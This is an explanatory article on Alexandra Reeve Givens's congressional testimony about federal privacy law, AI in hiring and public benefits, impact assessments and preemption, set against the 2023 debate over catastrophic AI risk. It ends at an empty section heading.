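# Alexandra Reeve Givens's testimony to Congress on AI, privacy and civil rights

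## The hearings, and the harms she asked Congress to put first

Alexandra Reeve Givens is president and chief executive of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonpartisan American nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in technology. Between March 2023 and January 2026, she testified before four committees of Congress on data privacy and artificial intelligence. Her main request, which changed little over that time, was for a national privacy law and rules for the AI systems that already help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit.

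Before joining the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), Givens was founding executive director of the Institute for Technology Law & Policy at Georgetown Law, according to CDT's witness biography, *Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023). Earlier, she was chief counsel for intellectual property and antitrust on the Senate Judiciary Committee. Aspen Ideas' *Alexandra Reeve Givens* dates her work for that committee to 2011–2016, so she had experience of hearings as a staff member before she testified.

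| Date | Committee | Hearing title | Her subject | Other witnesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2023 | House Energy and Commerce, Subcommittee on Innovation, Data, and Commerce | Promoting U.S. Innovation and Individual Liberty through a National Standard for Data Privacy | The need for a federal privacy law | Graham Mudd, among others |
| 8 March 2023 | Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs | Artificial Intelligence: Risks and Opportunities | AI in decisions about jobs, housing, lending and public benefits | Suresh Venkatasubramanian (Brown University); Jason Matheny (RAND Corporation) |
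| 13 June 2023 | Senate Judiciary, Subcommittee on Human Rights and the Law | Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights | Police face recognition; generative AI and elections | Geoffrey Cain (Foundation for American Innovation); Aleksander Madry (MIT); Jennifer DeStefano |
| 14 January 2026 | House Education and Workforce | Building an AI-Ready America | AI at work and in schools | Chaya Nayak (OpenAI); Adeel Khan (MagicSchool AI); Kevin Frazier (University of Texas) |

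Givens testified alongside a variety of witnesses. She filed *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023) for the privacy hearing, where Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) records that the witnesses included a company founder, Mudd. For the June hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2023) lists the witness DeStefano as the victim of a deepfake kidnapping and extortion scam. ACTE's *House Holds Hearing on Building an AI-Ready America* (2026) shows that two of the three other witnesses at the 2026 hearing came from companies that sell AI.

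Most of her subjects are high-risk uses of AI, meaning those that affect a person's rights or access to work, housing, credit, benefits or schooling. Whether a use is high-risk depends on the setting rather than the software's power, so the term covers a crude scoring program that screens tenants but not a far more capable chatbot that drafts birthday poems.

A rule or tool has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disadvantages a legally protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. Intentional discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, requires that someone treat people differently because of a protected trait. An employer who orders software to reject everyone over 60 discriminates intentionally. Software that marks down gaps in a work history may have a disparate impact, because it may turn away more people who took time off for childcare or illness,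 even though nobody mentioned sex or disability. *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2026) gives a similar example. The distinction matters more with machine learning than with older software, because the system derives its rule from past decisions and the rule may have no author whose motive a court could examine.

### What counts as testimony

Witnesses file written testimony with the committee, a full statement with sources. The statement Givens filed for 13 June 2023 has eleven pages and 52 footnotes. In oral testimony, a witness gives a short spoken version, usually about five minutes long, and then answers members' questions in person. Members may later send further questions for the record, and the committee prints the witness's written answers with the rest of the testimony. Most of the evidence for Givens's claims is therefore in her written statements, while her live answers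 show how she handled questions she had not chosen.

The committee chair convenes a hearing and the majority party picks most of the witnesses, while the minority picks its own, often just one. This arrangement broke down on 8 March 2023. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the printed record of the hearing, documents the dispute. Gary Peters, the Democratic chair, said that preparations had begun a month earlier and that he had received the Republicans' choice, the psychologist Jordan Peterson, at 8 p.m. on the Friday before, with a request to appear by video. Peters insisted that witnesses attend in person and first give an interview to staff of both parties. Ron Johnson, the acting senior Republican, called that a veto over the minority's witness and announced that no Republican would attend.

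Givens took questions that day only from Democrats and one independent, Kyrsten Sinema. The lack of Republican questions was something of a waste, because the passages Johnson read aloud from Peterson's statement covered subjects Givens took up in 2023. They warned of camera surveillance, deepfakes just before an election, and how few rights people have over their digital records.

On 24 October 2023, Givens was one of 21 participants in the Senate AI Insight Forum on innovation, along with the investor Marc Andreessen and Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute. She submitted a paper, but her appearance was not testimony, since no committee had called her as a witness. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, a group of senators, set up the forums to complement committee hearings, reasoning that AI does not fit within any one committee's jurisdiction. The senators moderated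 the discussions and wanted the experts to challenge one another.

That paper, *Statement of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023), disputes the idea that rules against AI harms hold back innovation. A small business that is considering a hiring tool, she wrote, has no good way to judge whether the tool discriminates, and common standards would give it grounds for trust. She asked Congress for five things:

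- mandatory audits or impact assessments, which companies could not satisfy by certifying themselves against vague standards;
- baseline protections for civil rights, privacy and data security, including a ban on discrimination by AI systems;
- separate laws for particular high-risk uses;
- high standards for the government's own AI;
- research money for methods of testing systems and reducing their harms.

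In May 2024 the Working Group published a policy roadmap that partly overlaps with this list. The senators backed a strong comprehensive privacy law, with limits on how much data companies collect, and called for proper testing of AI that the government buys. They were more cautious on discrimination. They wanted existing law to apply to AI and suggested that committees impose case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses "if necessary". They acknowledged that "some have concerns" about disparate impact and encouraged committees to explore it. They proposed no general duty to carry out impact assessments, but encouraged companies to test their systems and asked committees to work out when testing before release should be compulsory. They also called for spending of at least $32 billion a year on non-defence AI innovation. More than 150 experts took part in the nine forums, so none of this can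 be traced to Givens in particular, but judging by the roadmap, her request for privacy legislation had support in both parties and her request for mandatory assessments did not.

### The argument for present harms

Two weeks before the June hearing, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Givens addressed the debate over that risk in her written statement for the hearing, *Testimony of Alexandra Reeve Givens* (2023). She had given part of her answer on 8 March, when Peters asked each witness about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities in all areas. Together, the two texts form an argument with four premises.

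1. AI systems are harming people now. Police have jailed people on false face-recognition matches, and a Michigan system wrongly classed up to 40,000 unemployment claims as fraud.
2. The harm is systemic. One prejudiced recruiter affects one office, but a faulty hiring tool that many companies buy can affect a whole sector.
3. Congress has remedies within reach, among them disclosure rules, limits on police use and better enforcement of laws already on the books.
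4. More advanced AI will raise many of the same problems in a "supercharged" form, and agencies that cannot cope with today's systems will not cope with those.

The first three premises imply that Congress should act on present harms without waiting for the debate over extinction to end. This conclusion is modest enough that someone who fears extinction can accept it. The fourth premise supports a stronger conclusion, which Givens gave to Peters, that the government must get the fundamentals right before it can even begin to think about the next generation of issues. She did not say that advanced AI was impossible or far off. She deferred to her technical colleagues on its likelihood, saying, "I never want to make a prediction on a congressional panel."

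Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, went further than she did. He told Peters that general intelligence did not seriously worry him, because a person wrongly sent to jail suffers the same injury whether the error comes from a simple model or an advanced one. He expected more powerful systems to bring no new kinds of harm.

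The June statement ends with a separate argument about the word "existential". Givens wrote that existential threats "can also include threats to the fabric of society", and named the erosion of individual rights, equality, economic mobility, and the informed public debate on which democracy depends. The reasoning seems to be that a democracy consists of these things, so a society could lose them and cease to exist as a democracy even if all its members survived.

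How much this proves depends on what "existential" means. Writers on existential risk generally reserve the word for human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, because nobody can recover from either. Lost rights might qualify if AI made the loss permanent, for example by giving a government surveillance that no opposition could escape. Givens described surveillance of that sort in Iran, but she did not argue that biased hiring tools or false election messages lead to anything irreversible. Her point works better as a claim that damage to democratic institutions deserves the urgency then given to extinction than as a claim that the two dangers are of the same kind.

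### Matheny's testimony, and the case for catastrophic risk

The third witness on 8 March was Jason Matheny, president of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institution that runs several research centres for the federal government. He warned the committee about new cyber weapons, large-scale disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons. He said governments would struggle with these threats because private companies drive AI development and employ most of the people who understand it, AI moves faster than policy, and intelligence agencies have few signs to help them distinguish harmless use from malicious use.

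He explained the mechanisms in his answers to senators. Language models can write computer code, so many more people might become able to carry out cyberattacks that then required a state's resources. The most dangerous pathogens are ones that do not occur in nature but that people could construct, and AI could speed up that work. He was especially worried about pathogens aimed at particular ethnic groups.

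Matheny proposed eight actions. One was to treat the high-performance computing hardware behind AI as critical infrastructure and to consider requirements for tracking where it goes and what people use it for. He also wanted more spending on biodefence, Department of Homeland Security cyber exercises that keep up with AI, more intelligence on foreign developers, and short-term government posts for outside experts. His proposals for safety and privacy requirements in federal purchasing, and for a regulatory framework that weighed civil liberties along with security, were similar to Givens's. Asked about artificial general intelligence, he said he did not know how near it was, and that third-party audits and control of the hardware supply chain would be worth having either way.

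His testimony doesn't fit well with the premise that future problems are present ones supercharged. In the cases Givens described, a system makes a bad decision about a person, and the remedy is to test it, disclose its use and let the person challenge the result. The victim of an engineered pathogen is not the subject of any automated decision, and the software may have worked exactly as its user wished. Assessing the impact of a hiring tool would not prevent that harm, and someone whose benefits were cut off by a faulty program would get no help from the tracking of computer chips. The two problems share a narrower set of remedies, chiefly independent testing and a civil service that understands the technology.

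People who put catastrophic risk first can therefore accept everything Givens said about present harms and still disagree with her priorities. A state can release and compensate a man it has wrongly jailed, however poorly the money makes up for it, and legislators can learn from his case. After an engineered pandemic, or the loss of control over a powerful system, there may be no chance to legislate better next time, so rules to prevent such disasters have to be in place before they happen. Peters made much the same point right after Givens answered him, saying that AI was moving so fast that Congress might no longer be able to wait and see how a technology turned out before regulating it.

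Some of the volunteers behind the extinction statement replied in TIME to the charge of distraction. They agreed that AI was sustaining human rights abuses and discrimination, but called the choice between ongoing and emergent risks a false dichotomy that made common root causes harder to address. A company that releases a system without adequate tests, for instance, may endanger both job applicants and national security. Their argument is compatible with her first three premises.

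Still, there is a tactical case for her emphasis. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) favours talking about AI risk more concretely, and cites civil rights, climate and gun rights as issues on which campaigns to raise public attention changed the political agenda. This argument concerns how to win support for a law and doesn't settle which danger is greater.

The 2023 debate distinguished present harms from future ones, but events have since made that distinction less clear. In September 2026, *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* (Hendrix, 2026) summarised one week's news: a cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI agents, Iranian use of an Anthropic model to target US warships, and a possible attempt to make biological weapons with AI, which Anthropic had blocked. These are close to the threats Matheny listed, and a legislator who puts present harms first would now have to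 include them. Three days later, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations asked the Senate for binding government safety standards, with mandatory independent audits of advanced models. Common Cause, Consumer Reports and Public Citizen signed the letter alongside the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, so consumer and democracy groups were by then also warning of catastrophic risks.

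Givens had left room for such laws well before that. In her June 2023 statement, she noted that disclosure rules need not rule out specific regulation of highly capable models. In October, she told the Insight Forum that Congress should legislate on issues such as "the biosecurity and national security risks" of frontier models, the most advanced ones. This is consistent with the modest version of her argument, but less consistent with the claim that fundamentals must come first. In January 2026, she again emphasized systems already in use. She told the House Education and Workforce Committee that an AI-ready America means more than faster adoption, and asked it to attend to the rights, safety and well-being of workers, students and their families. The hearing was about jobs and schools and gave her little occasion to discuss pathogens, so her emphasis there does not show how she weighs catastrophic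 risk.

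## A federal privacy law as a protection for civil rights

American law has long banned discrimination in housing, lending and employment. On 1 March 2023, Givens told a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee that the trade in personal data still exposed people to such discrimination, and she asked for a national privacy law. Members of both parties attended the hearing, and nearly everyone who spoke wanted some kind of privacy law.

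### How data leads to discrimination

Givens started with the scale of data collection. Opening a web page can set off hundreds of trackers, she wrote, and a phone app may sell its user's location to any buyer, revealing where the user works, prays and sees a doctor. Data brokers, companies that most people have never dealt with, combine such records into profiles and sell them. A 2013 Senate report described lists with names like "Rural and Barely Making It" and "Ethnic Second-City Strugglers", and a 2023 Duke University report described one called "Consumers with Clinical Depression in the United States".

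The profiles do harm when someone uses them to choose who gets an offer. Givens pointed to predatory lenders who target veterans and families in a medical crisis with advertisements for payday loans. With jobs and housing, the danger is that some people never see the offer. Even if a platform forbids advertisers to select an audience by race or religion, a person's zip code or the pages they have liked can serve as proxies. The older civil rights laws are hard to use in these cases because someone who never saw an advertisement for an apartment has no refusal to complain about.

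Employers, lenders and landlords also feed personal data into systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Givens told Yvette Clarke, a New York Democrat, about a résumé-screening tool that favoured applicants named Jared and those who had played lacrosse at school or college. Limits on data collection would not have prevented this, because an employer needs applicants' résumés. To protect civil rights, a privacy law therefore has to restrict what companies do with data they hold legitimately. Givens asked for a ban on discriminatory uses as well as limits on collection.

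### Why consent does not prevent it

Most American privacy protection relies on notice and consent. Companies may collect whatever data they like if they disclose this to customers, usually in a long privacy policy. Givens cited an academic estimate that reading every policy a person encounters in a year would take 244 hours. Refusing is often unrealistic too, since someone whose family keeps in touch through one social network cannot easily leave it. She did not think more consent boxes would help. The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, relies largely on consent, and in her view it has led to a stream of annoying pop-ups, often designed to steer Europeans towards accepting.

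Consent is an even weaker protection against discrimination, because a person who agrees to share their shopping history can hardly foresee that a lender will later infer an illness from it.

Existing law does not cover much of this. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive practices, but a company that accurately discloses what it collects has not deceived anyone. Jessica Rich, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, explained in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Promoting U.S. Innovation and Individual Liberty* (2023), the printed record of the hearing, that unfairness is hard to prove because the agency must show substantial injury, and privacy injuries are often subjective. The FTC also cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices.

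Laws for particular sectors also have gaps. Givens told Tim Walberg, a Michigan Republican, that the federal health privacy law does not cover the commercial apps in which people record their moods or symptoms. When he asked about children, she warned against protecting only them, because sites would then have to check users' ages, which can undermine privacy.

CDT counted this as the 31st congressional hearing on consumer privacy in five years. Rich thought there had probably been several hundred since she joined the debate. Greg Pence, an Indiana Republican, said the count had made him throw out his prepared comments, and he asked whether companies could pay people for their data instead. Givens answered that payment would not give people the protections they needed. She said advertising firms would still compete to build the most detailed profiles, and she called that competition a market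 failure.

### Data minimization

Her alternative was data minimization, a rule that a company may collect and use only the personal data it needs for a permitted purpose. Caitriona Fitzgerald of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) later illustrated the rule with two phone apps, as Hendrix (2026) records in *House Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Hosts Hearing*. She said people expect a weather app to collect their location but not to sell it to a dozen brokers, and they don't expect a flashlight app to collect their location at all.

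Under notice and consent, the weather company states in its policy that it collects precise location and shares it with partners. Once the user taps "accept", the company may sell a record of her movements to a broker, who may resell it to a lender. Under data minimization, the company may still collect her location, though perhaps only her town, because a forecast depends on it. It cannot sell the record, because forecasting does not require the sale. The flashlight company cannot collect her location even if it clearly asks for permission.

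One weakness of the rule is that somebody must decide what data a service needs. A company might describe its product as "forecasts and personalised local offers" and claim to need far more data. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on how tightly the law defines a permitted purpose and on who enforces it.

Givens also offered data minimization as an answer to members whose main worry was China. Florida Republican Neal Dunn asked whether the law should keep American data inside the country, and Kat Cammack, from the same state and party, asked about keeping servers there. Givens opposed both ideas as hard to enforce and harmful to the worldwide flow of information. She preferred that companies hold and share less data.

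### What the ADPPA would have done

Givens asked the subcommittee to take up the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA) again. The full committee had approved this bipartisan bill by 53 votes to 2 in 2022, but it never received a floor vote. Its main provisions were these:

- Companies could collect only data that was reasonably necessary and proportionate to the service a customer requested, with stricter rules for sensitive data such as health records and precise location.
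- Companies could not use personal data to discriminate, and large data holders had to assess the impact of their algorithms.
- Advertisers could not target children under 17.
- Data brokers had to register with the FTC, and a person could opt out of all of them through a single mechanism.
- The FTC, state attorneys general and, in some cases, individuals could enforce the law.
- The law would displace many state privacy laws but leave others in force.

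Givens called the bill a "reasonable middle ground". She would have liked it to displace fewer state laws, give individuals a broader right to sue, and impose higher penalties on brokers who failed to register. She defended the rest, including a provision letting the FTC add new kinds of sensitive data. She told Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, that nobody could foresee how companies would use data in 20 years.

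Debbie Lesko, an Arizona Republican, said police organisations feared losing the data they buy from brokers. Givens replied that police could still get records from the companies that first collected them, and that the bill already limited people's right to delete data when deletion might affect an investigation. Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, thought the loss was a reason to support the bill. Police often need a warrant to get records from the original holder but can buy them from a broker without one, and Givens agreed that such purchases circumvent the Constitution's limits on searches.

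### Who would enforce it

A private right of action lets individuals, not only government agencies, sue under a law. Givens considered it essential because public enforcers would never keep up with the volume of commercial data. Rich said the FTC had only about 50 people dedicated to privacy. Givens supported a larger budget for the agency, citing a Congressional Budget Office estimate that each extra dollar would reduce the deficit by more than three dollars. State attorneys general would add staff and local knowledge. Even so, without a right to sue, a person whose case interested none of these officials would have no remedy.

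Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the full committee, worried that lawyers would use the right to extract money from businesses. Givens replied with a list of safeguards already in the bill:

1. Individuals could sue under only some of its provisions, and never against small businesses.
2. They could win compensation for actual harm and a court order to stop the practice, but no fixed sum for each violation.
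3. They had to notify the FTC and state attorneys general before suing and then wait 60 days, in case a public enforcer wanted the case.
4. Companies would get a chance to correct some violations first.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, still opposed private suits. He said that in his state such suits under labour law had led to abusive claims brought for profit, and that the FTC and the states had enough authority to enforce a privacy law. Rich shared some of his worry and had said that private litigation sometimes benefits attorneys more than consumers, but she thought the debate had moved past excluding such suits altogether.

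The ACLU (2022), a civil liberties organisation, had made the opposite complaint about the ADPPA, calling its private right of action "hamstrung by numerous deficits". The complaint has some merit, because if privacy injuries are as hard to prove as Rich said, a person who can recover only for proven harm may find no lawyer willing to take the case. The safeguards Givens listed were a good answer to the fear of frivolous suits, but they would also have kept out some sound ones. The right would probably have been more useful for obtaining court orders against harmful practices than for winning compensation.

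### The bills that followed

In 2024 the committee tried again with the American Privacy Rights Act. Jain (2024), CDT's vice president of policy, testified on the draft that April. The draft kept data minimization and a private right of action, and business groups attacked it for both. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill relied on "the private trial bar" for enforcement, restricted services that consumers enjoy, and failed to create a single national standard. In June 2024 the bill's sponsors removed its provisions on civil rights and algorithms, and civil rights groups withdrew their support in response. House Republican leaders still opposed the bill, and the committee cancelled its planned vote.

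John Joyce, a Pennsylvania Republican, led the working group that spent 15 months on the SECURE Data Act (H.R. 8413) and sought agreement among the committee's Republicans. At the hearing on 3 June 2026, Jan Schakowsky, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, complained that Democrats had been left out. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised the bill for adopting the structure of 21 of the 22 comprehensive state privacy laws. The bill would let people see, correct, delete and move their data, and opt out of its sale. It would require companies to get consent to use sensitive data, but it has no private right of action.

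Witnesses disagreed about whether the bill contains data minimization. Ashli Watts of the Kentucky Chamber of Commerce called its standard reasonable. Fitzgerald and Frank Pallone, the full committee's senior Democrat, said it lets companies collect whatever data they want as long as they disclose it. If they are right, the weather company could keep selling data on its users' movements once users tapped "accept" again. Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026) noted that supporters were promoting the bill as an alternative to Europe's regulations. Yet Tyler Bridegan, a former privacy enforcer for Texas who supported the effort, told members that the bill's consent rule for sensitive data resembled the GDPR's. Givens had criticised the European law for this reliance on consent.

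In a submission to the House privacy working group a year earlier, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) argued that limits on data would make it harder for companies to violate civil rights laws, and cited a survey in which 72% of Republicans and 79% of Democrats supported such limits. The submission also referred to a CDT article entitled *States Are Letting Us Down on Privacy*. A federal bill that is modelled on those state laws and allows no private suits is very different from what Givens requested in 2023. As of the June hearing, the bill was still in committee, and Joyce hoped to take it to the House floor. Goodloe favoured the bill but said it would need support from both parties to become law.

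### Preemption, from privacy to AI

A federal law preempts state laws when it displaces them on the same matter. Businesses want preemption because complying with many different laws is expensive. At the 2023 hearing, Buddy Carter, a Georgia Republican, cited an estimate that the growing patchwork of state privacy laws would cost more than $1 trillion over ten years, with small firms paying at least $200 billion of that. Obernolte, who had helped write California's privacy law, wanted Congress to displace state laws completely because he thought two people starting a company in a garage would struggle even if only some state laws remained.

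Givens accepted some preemption but wanted to keep state civil rights laws, general consumer protection laws and rules on matters such as data breaches, where states had often acted first. She told Diana Harshbarger, a Tennessee Republican, that companies had operated under many of these laws for years. This is a fair reply to the cost argument, though Obernolte was right that partial preemption leaves some of the patchwork of state laws in place. Rich thought total preemption was no longer politically possible. She added that many consumer groups considered the ADPPA stronger than existing state laws in most respects.

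The SECURE Data Act is a worse bargain on those terms. Pallone said it would invalidate any state law that relates to its provisions, including civil rights laws. EPIC listed hundreds of laws at risk, and Fitzgerald told members that passing the bill would be worse than having no federal privacy law. The number of laws actually invalidated would depend on how courts read the bill's preemption clause. According to Maui Now's *Hawaiʻi OCP opposes federal act* (2026), Hawaii's consumer protection office also warned that the bill would stop the state legislature from strengthening its laws as new technologies created new risks.

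By then Congress was also debating whether to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on them as part of a budget bill, and in July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. A month later, Givens told the House Education and Workforce Committee that Congress should not block such laws.

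Her opposition to the moratorium is consistent with her support for the ADPPA, a privacy bill that would have overridden many state laws, if preemption is acceptable only when it brings strong federal protection. The ADPPA would have replaced state rules with national ones that were mostly stronger, and given new rights to people in states without a privacy law. The moratorium would have suspended state rules without putting comparable safeguards in their place.

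Her positions on preemption are still in some tension. The ADPPA had its own provisions on algorithms, so the preemption she accepted in 2023 could also have overridden state AI rules. States had passed few such rules at the time, and the FTC's power to add categories of sensitive data would have only partly made up for the authority states lost. Her confidence that states act first on new problems is also a reason to oppose permanent preemption, even by a good law. She can consistently support a strong federal AI law that displaces some state laws, but on her own reasoning it should leave states room to deal with harms that Congress did not foresee.

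A later proposal comes closer to testing this. In June 2026, Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, reported on a bipartisan House plan that would preempt state laws for three years and write existing federal AI programmes into law. Three years is much shorter than ten, and states could return to the subject afterwards. But existing programmes are a poor substitute for enforceable rights, so by the standard Givens applied to privacy, the plan would also have to impose duties on the companies that build and use AI.

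## Testing, disclosure and enforcement when AI decides about jobs and benefits

Givens wanted rules for automated decisions themselves, as well as a privacy law to limit the data that goes into them. She set out these rules in testimony to the Senate Homeland Security Committee on 8 March 2023 and the House Education and Workforce Committee on 14 January 2026.

### Hiring tools and benefits systems that failed

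In both written statements, Givens described a reporter who took an automated video interview designed for English and answered in German. The software still rated her a 73% match for the job. A psychologist working with the company explained that the algorithm had "pulled personality traits from her voice". Givens pointed out that voices vary with age, gender, nationality and disability, so a tool that scores intonation may also discriminate. The psychologist came close to admitting that the software could score an interview without regard to the answers, though one reporter's test can't show how often such tools go wrong. Venkatasubramanian told the senators that no science supports inferring people's emotions from their expressions or the way they walk.

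Amazon abandoned a résumé-screening tool after finding that it marked down applicants who mentioned women's colleges or women's sports teams. In 2026 Givens added a study in which ChatGPT ranked résumés lower when they listed disability-related honours. She also cited iTutorGroup, which paid $365,000 in 2023 to settle a case brought by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination. The company's software had automatically rejected applicants over 55 or 60. That case needed no new law, because an age cut-off is easy to recognise as discrimination once someone finds it.

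Her main example from government was MiDAS, a fraud-detection system that Michigan's unemployment agency used from 2013 to 2015. It wrongly classed between 20,000 and 40,000 applications as fraudulent, partly because of errors in linking databases. The state took money from people's wages and bank accounts, and some of them went bankrupt. In October 2022, after seven years of litigation, Michigan announced a $20 million settlement. Divided among everyone the system wrongly flagged, that would be $500 to $1,000 each.

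Other states had similar problems. Courts in Idaho, Arkansas, Oregon and West Virginia found that automated systems for allocating home care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, had violated people's right to due process. The tools contained errors, officials could not explain the results, and nobody reviewed them properly. Some disabled people lost money for care they needed to live independently. California suspended 1.4 million unemployment accounts on one New Year's Eve and told their owners to prove their identity again through a private service. Several states' systems compared a selfie with a driving licence photo, which failed for people with older phones or little practice at taking selfies.

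The people in the Medicaid cases could invoke the Constitution, which requires the government to give them a fair chance to contest a decision. Private employers have no such duty to applicants, and rejected applicants may never learn that software was involved. The benefits failures did more documented damage, but faulty hiring tools are probably harder to detect.

### Four lessons from hiring

In her 2023 statement Givens drew four lessons from the hiring cases:

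1. A faulty tool does harm at scale, because many employers may buy the same one.
2. The businesses that buy it also suffer, since they may miss good candidates and face lawsuits.
3. Applicants often do not know that software is assessing them, and regulators are little better informed.
4. One company usually designs the tool and many others use it, so responsibility for testing is split.

She based her appeal to business on the second lesson. She wrote that some vendors' published accounts of their testing "fall far short". CDT had examined one such account, from the interview company HireVue, and found that the qualities HireVue claimed its software measured had little to do with the duties of particular jobs.

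Responsibility split between developer and employer is the hardest of these problems to legislate for. The developer knows how the tool works but not who will apply or what the job involves, and the employer, who knows the job, can't examine the tool's workings. Givens wanted repeated audits wherever a tool was in use because, she argued, AI tools learn and adapt as they run. Venkatasubramanian's testimony made clear that only some of them do. But even a tool that never changes can give worse results when a new employer uses it for a different job.

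### Assessments, audits and notices

An algorithmic impact assessment is a documented study of how an automated system works, whom it may harm and what the companies responsible have done about it. Suppose a chain of shops buys software that tests and ranks applicants for cashier jobs. In the assessment, the chain and the developer would record what the software measures and why it matters for the job. They would also check whether it ranks any group lower, consider how a deaf applicant would take the test, and record what they changed.

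An audit is a narrower check of the software against a set standard, for example by comparing the rates at which men and women pass. The result is more credible if the auditor is independent of both companies. With a notice, the employer only tells applicants that software will assess them. This gives them a chance to ask for an accommodation or to complain, but the employer can send a notice without testing anything.

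In 2023 Givens supported two bills that relied on assessments, the Algorithmic Accountability Act and the ADPPA, the privacy bill she had defended a week earlier. By her account, both would have made developers of AI for high-risk uses disclose how they designed their tools, test them, and share the analysis with an outside regulator (the FTC in both bills). Neither bill became law. Givens admitted that they were not a complete solution. A company can assess a bad tool thoroughly and still use it, but the assessment leaves a record that a regulator can act on.

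Companies also needed to know what to test for. In January 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal standards agency, had published its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to identifying, measuring and managing the risks of an AI system. When Peters asked what a responsible system would look like, Givens gave him NIST's list of characteristics, as the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs records:

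- valid, meaning that it does the job it is meant to do, and does it consistently;
- safe, and able to withstand attacks and recover from failures;
- open to scrutiny, with someone answerable for it;
- understandable, both in how it works and in what its results mean;
- protective of personal data;
- fair, with harmful bias kept under control.

Givens said each of these needed its own body of work. A small shop owner cannot tell from the word "valid" how to check a program that ranks cashiers, so Givens wanted NIST to publish case studies and agencies such as the EEOC to write guidance for their own sectors. She told Peters that a practical test of transparency was whether the information would help a small business decide whether to use a tool. When Sinema asked how well the government managed its own AI, Givens saw "quite a lot of room for growth" and wanted the White House budget office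 to speed up its guidance to agencies and the lists they were compiling of their AI systems.

### What the four-fifths rule measures

American regulators have long used the four-fifths rule as a rough test for disparate impact in hiring. They treat it as a warning sign if any group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest.

Say 250 men and 150 women apply to the chain of shops, and the software passes 100 of the men and 45 of the women. The men's rate is 40% and the women's is 30%. Dividing 30 by 40 gives 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the tool fails. If it had passed three more women, their rate would have been 32% and the ratio exactly 0.8. The tool would then not have failed, although men would still have had a clear advantage.

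The rule also doesn't account for the number of applicants. If ten men and ten women apply and the software selects five men and three women, the ratio of their selection rates is 0.6. One more woman would have raised it to 0.8, so the result may be due to chance. If 25,000 men and 25,000 women apply and the software selects 40% of the men and 33% of the women, the ratio is 0.825. The software satisfies the rule even though it selected 1,750 fewer women than men, a gap far too large to be due to chance.

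More importantly for Givens's argument, the rule does not measure whether the tool works. An employer who chose by coin toss would usually pass if there were enough applicants, and the software that scored the German interview might pass too. The rule is also a poor guide to disability discrimination, because disabilities differ so much that employers rarely have a meaningful group to compare. Givens had warned that vendors' tests for bias against women and people of color do not work for disability. The calculation also leaves out people who never saw the job advertised, because it starts with applicants.

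An employer can still defend a tool with a low selection-rate ratio by showing that it is job-related and necessary to the business. The applicant can then point to a less discriminatory alternative. Unlike a table of selection rates, an impact assessment that covered the tool's validity and its alternatives would supply evidence on both points.

### New York City's disclosure law

New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify applicants. In 2026 Givens cited *Null Compliance* (2024), a study in which Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for these documents during the law's first five months. Roughly 20 employers (about 5%) had posted audits, and about a dozen (3%) had posted notices.

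Some of the employers in that 95% probably used no tool that the law covers and so did not break it, but an outsider can't tell which ones. Employers decide for themselves whether their software falls under the law, and one whose recruiters glance at every score might conclude that the software merely advises them. Applicants rarely have the information to challenge that decision. Givens called the law "ineffectual" for this reason.

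Her diagnosis is convincing. The law relied on disclosure to expose bad tools, but nobody could enforce disclosure without already knowing who used the tools. An employer with an embarrassing audit also had a strong reason to decide it was exempt. She proposed broader definitions, clear duties to disclose and strong enforcement. A city could partly achieve this by making employers register every hiring tool, including those they consider exempt, and giving inspectors the power to check.

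### Software that manages workers

In 2023, Givens began to extend her argument beyond hiring when Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, asked her how the government should respond to AI in the workplace. Givens described warehouses where software dictates workers' every motion, and said the agencies responsible for workplace safety and labour had a role in the response.

Givens's 2026 statement describes how employers track workers' locations, keystrokes and breaks, and how some call centres score the empathy that staff express to callers. The software uses the data to set schedules and the pace of work, and employers use it in decisions about pay and discipline. Factory workers complained that the system left them no chance to rest. Givens argued that this raises the risk of injury and may discriminate against older, disabled, pregnant or breastfeeding workers who can do the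 job but need more breaks.

Testing for bias would not be enough here, because a quota can be dangerous even if it is accurately measured and the same for everyone. Rules must also limit what employers may demand or monitor. Givens pointed to two proposals, the federal Stop Spying Bosses Act and a New York bill, that would restrict the data employers may use about their workers. In a 2025 poll by CDT and two partners, in which workers deliberated before answering, participants strongly supported disclosure and favoured limits on location tracking and on productivity monitoring that harms their health.

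### What she asked for in 2026

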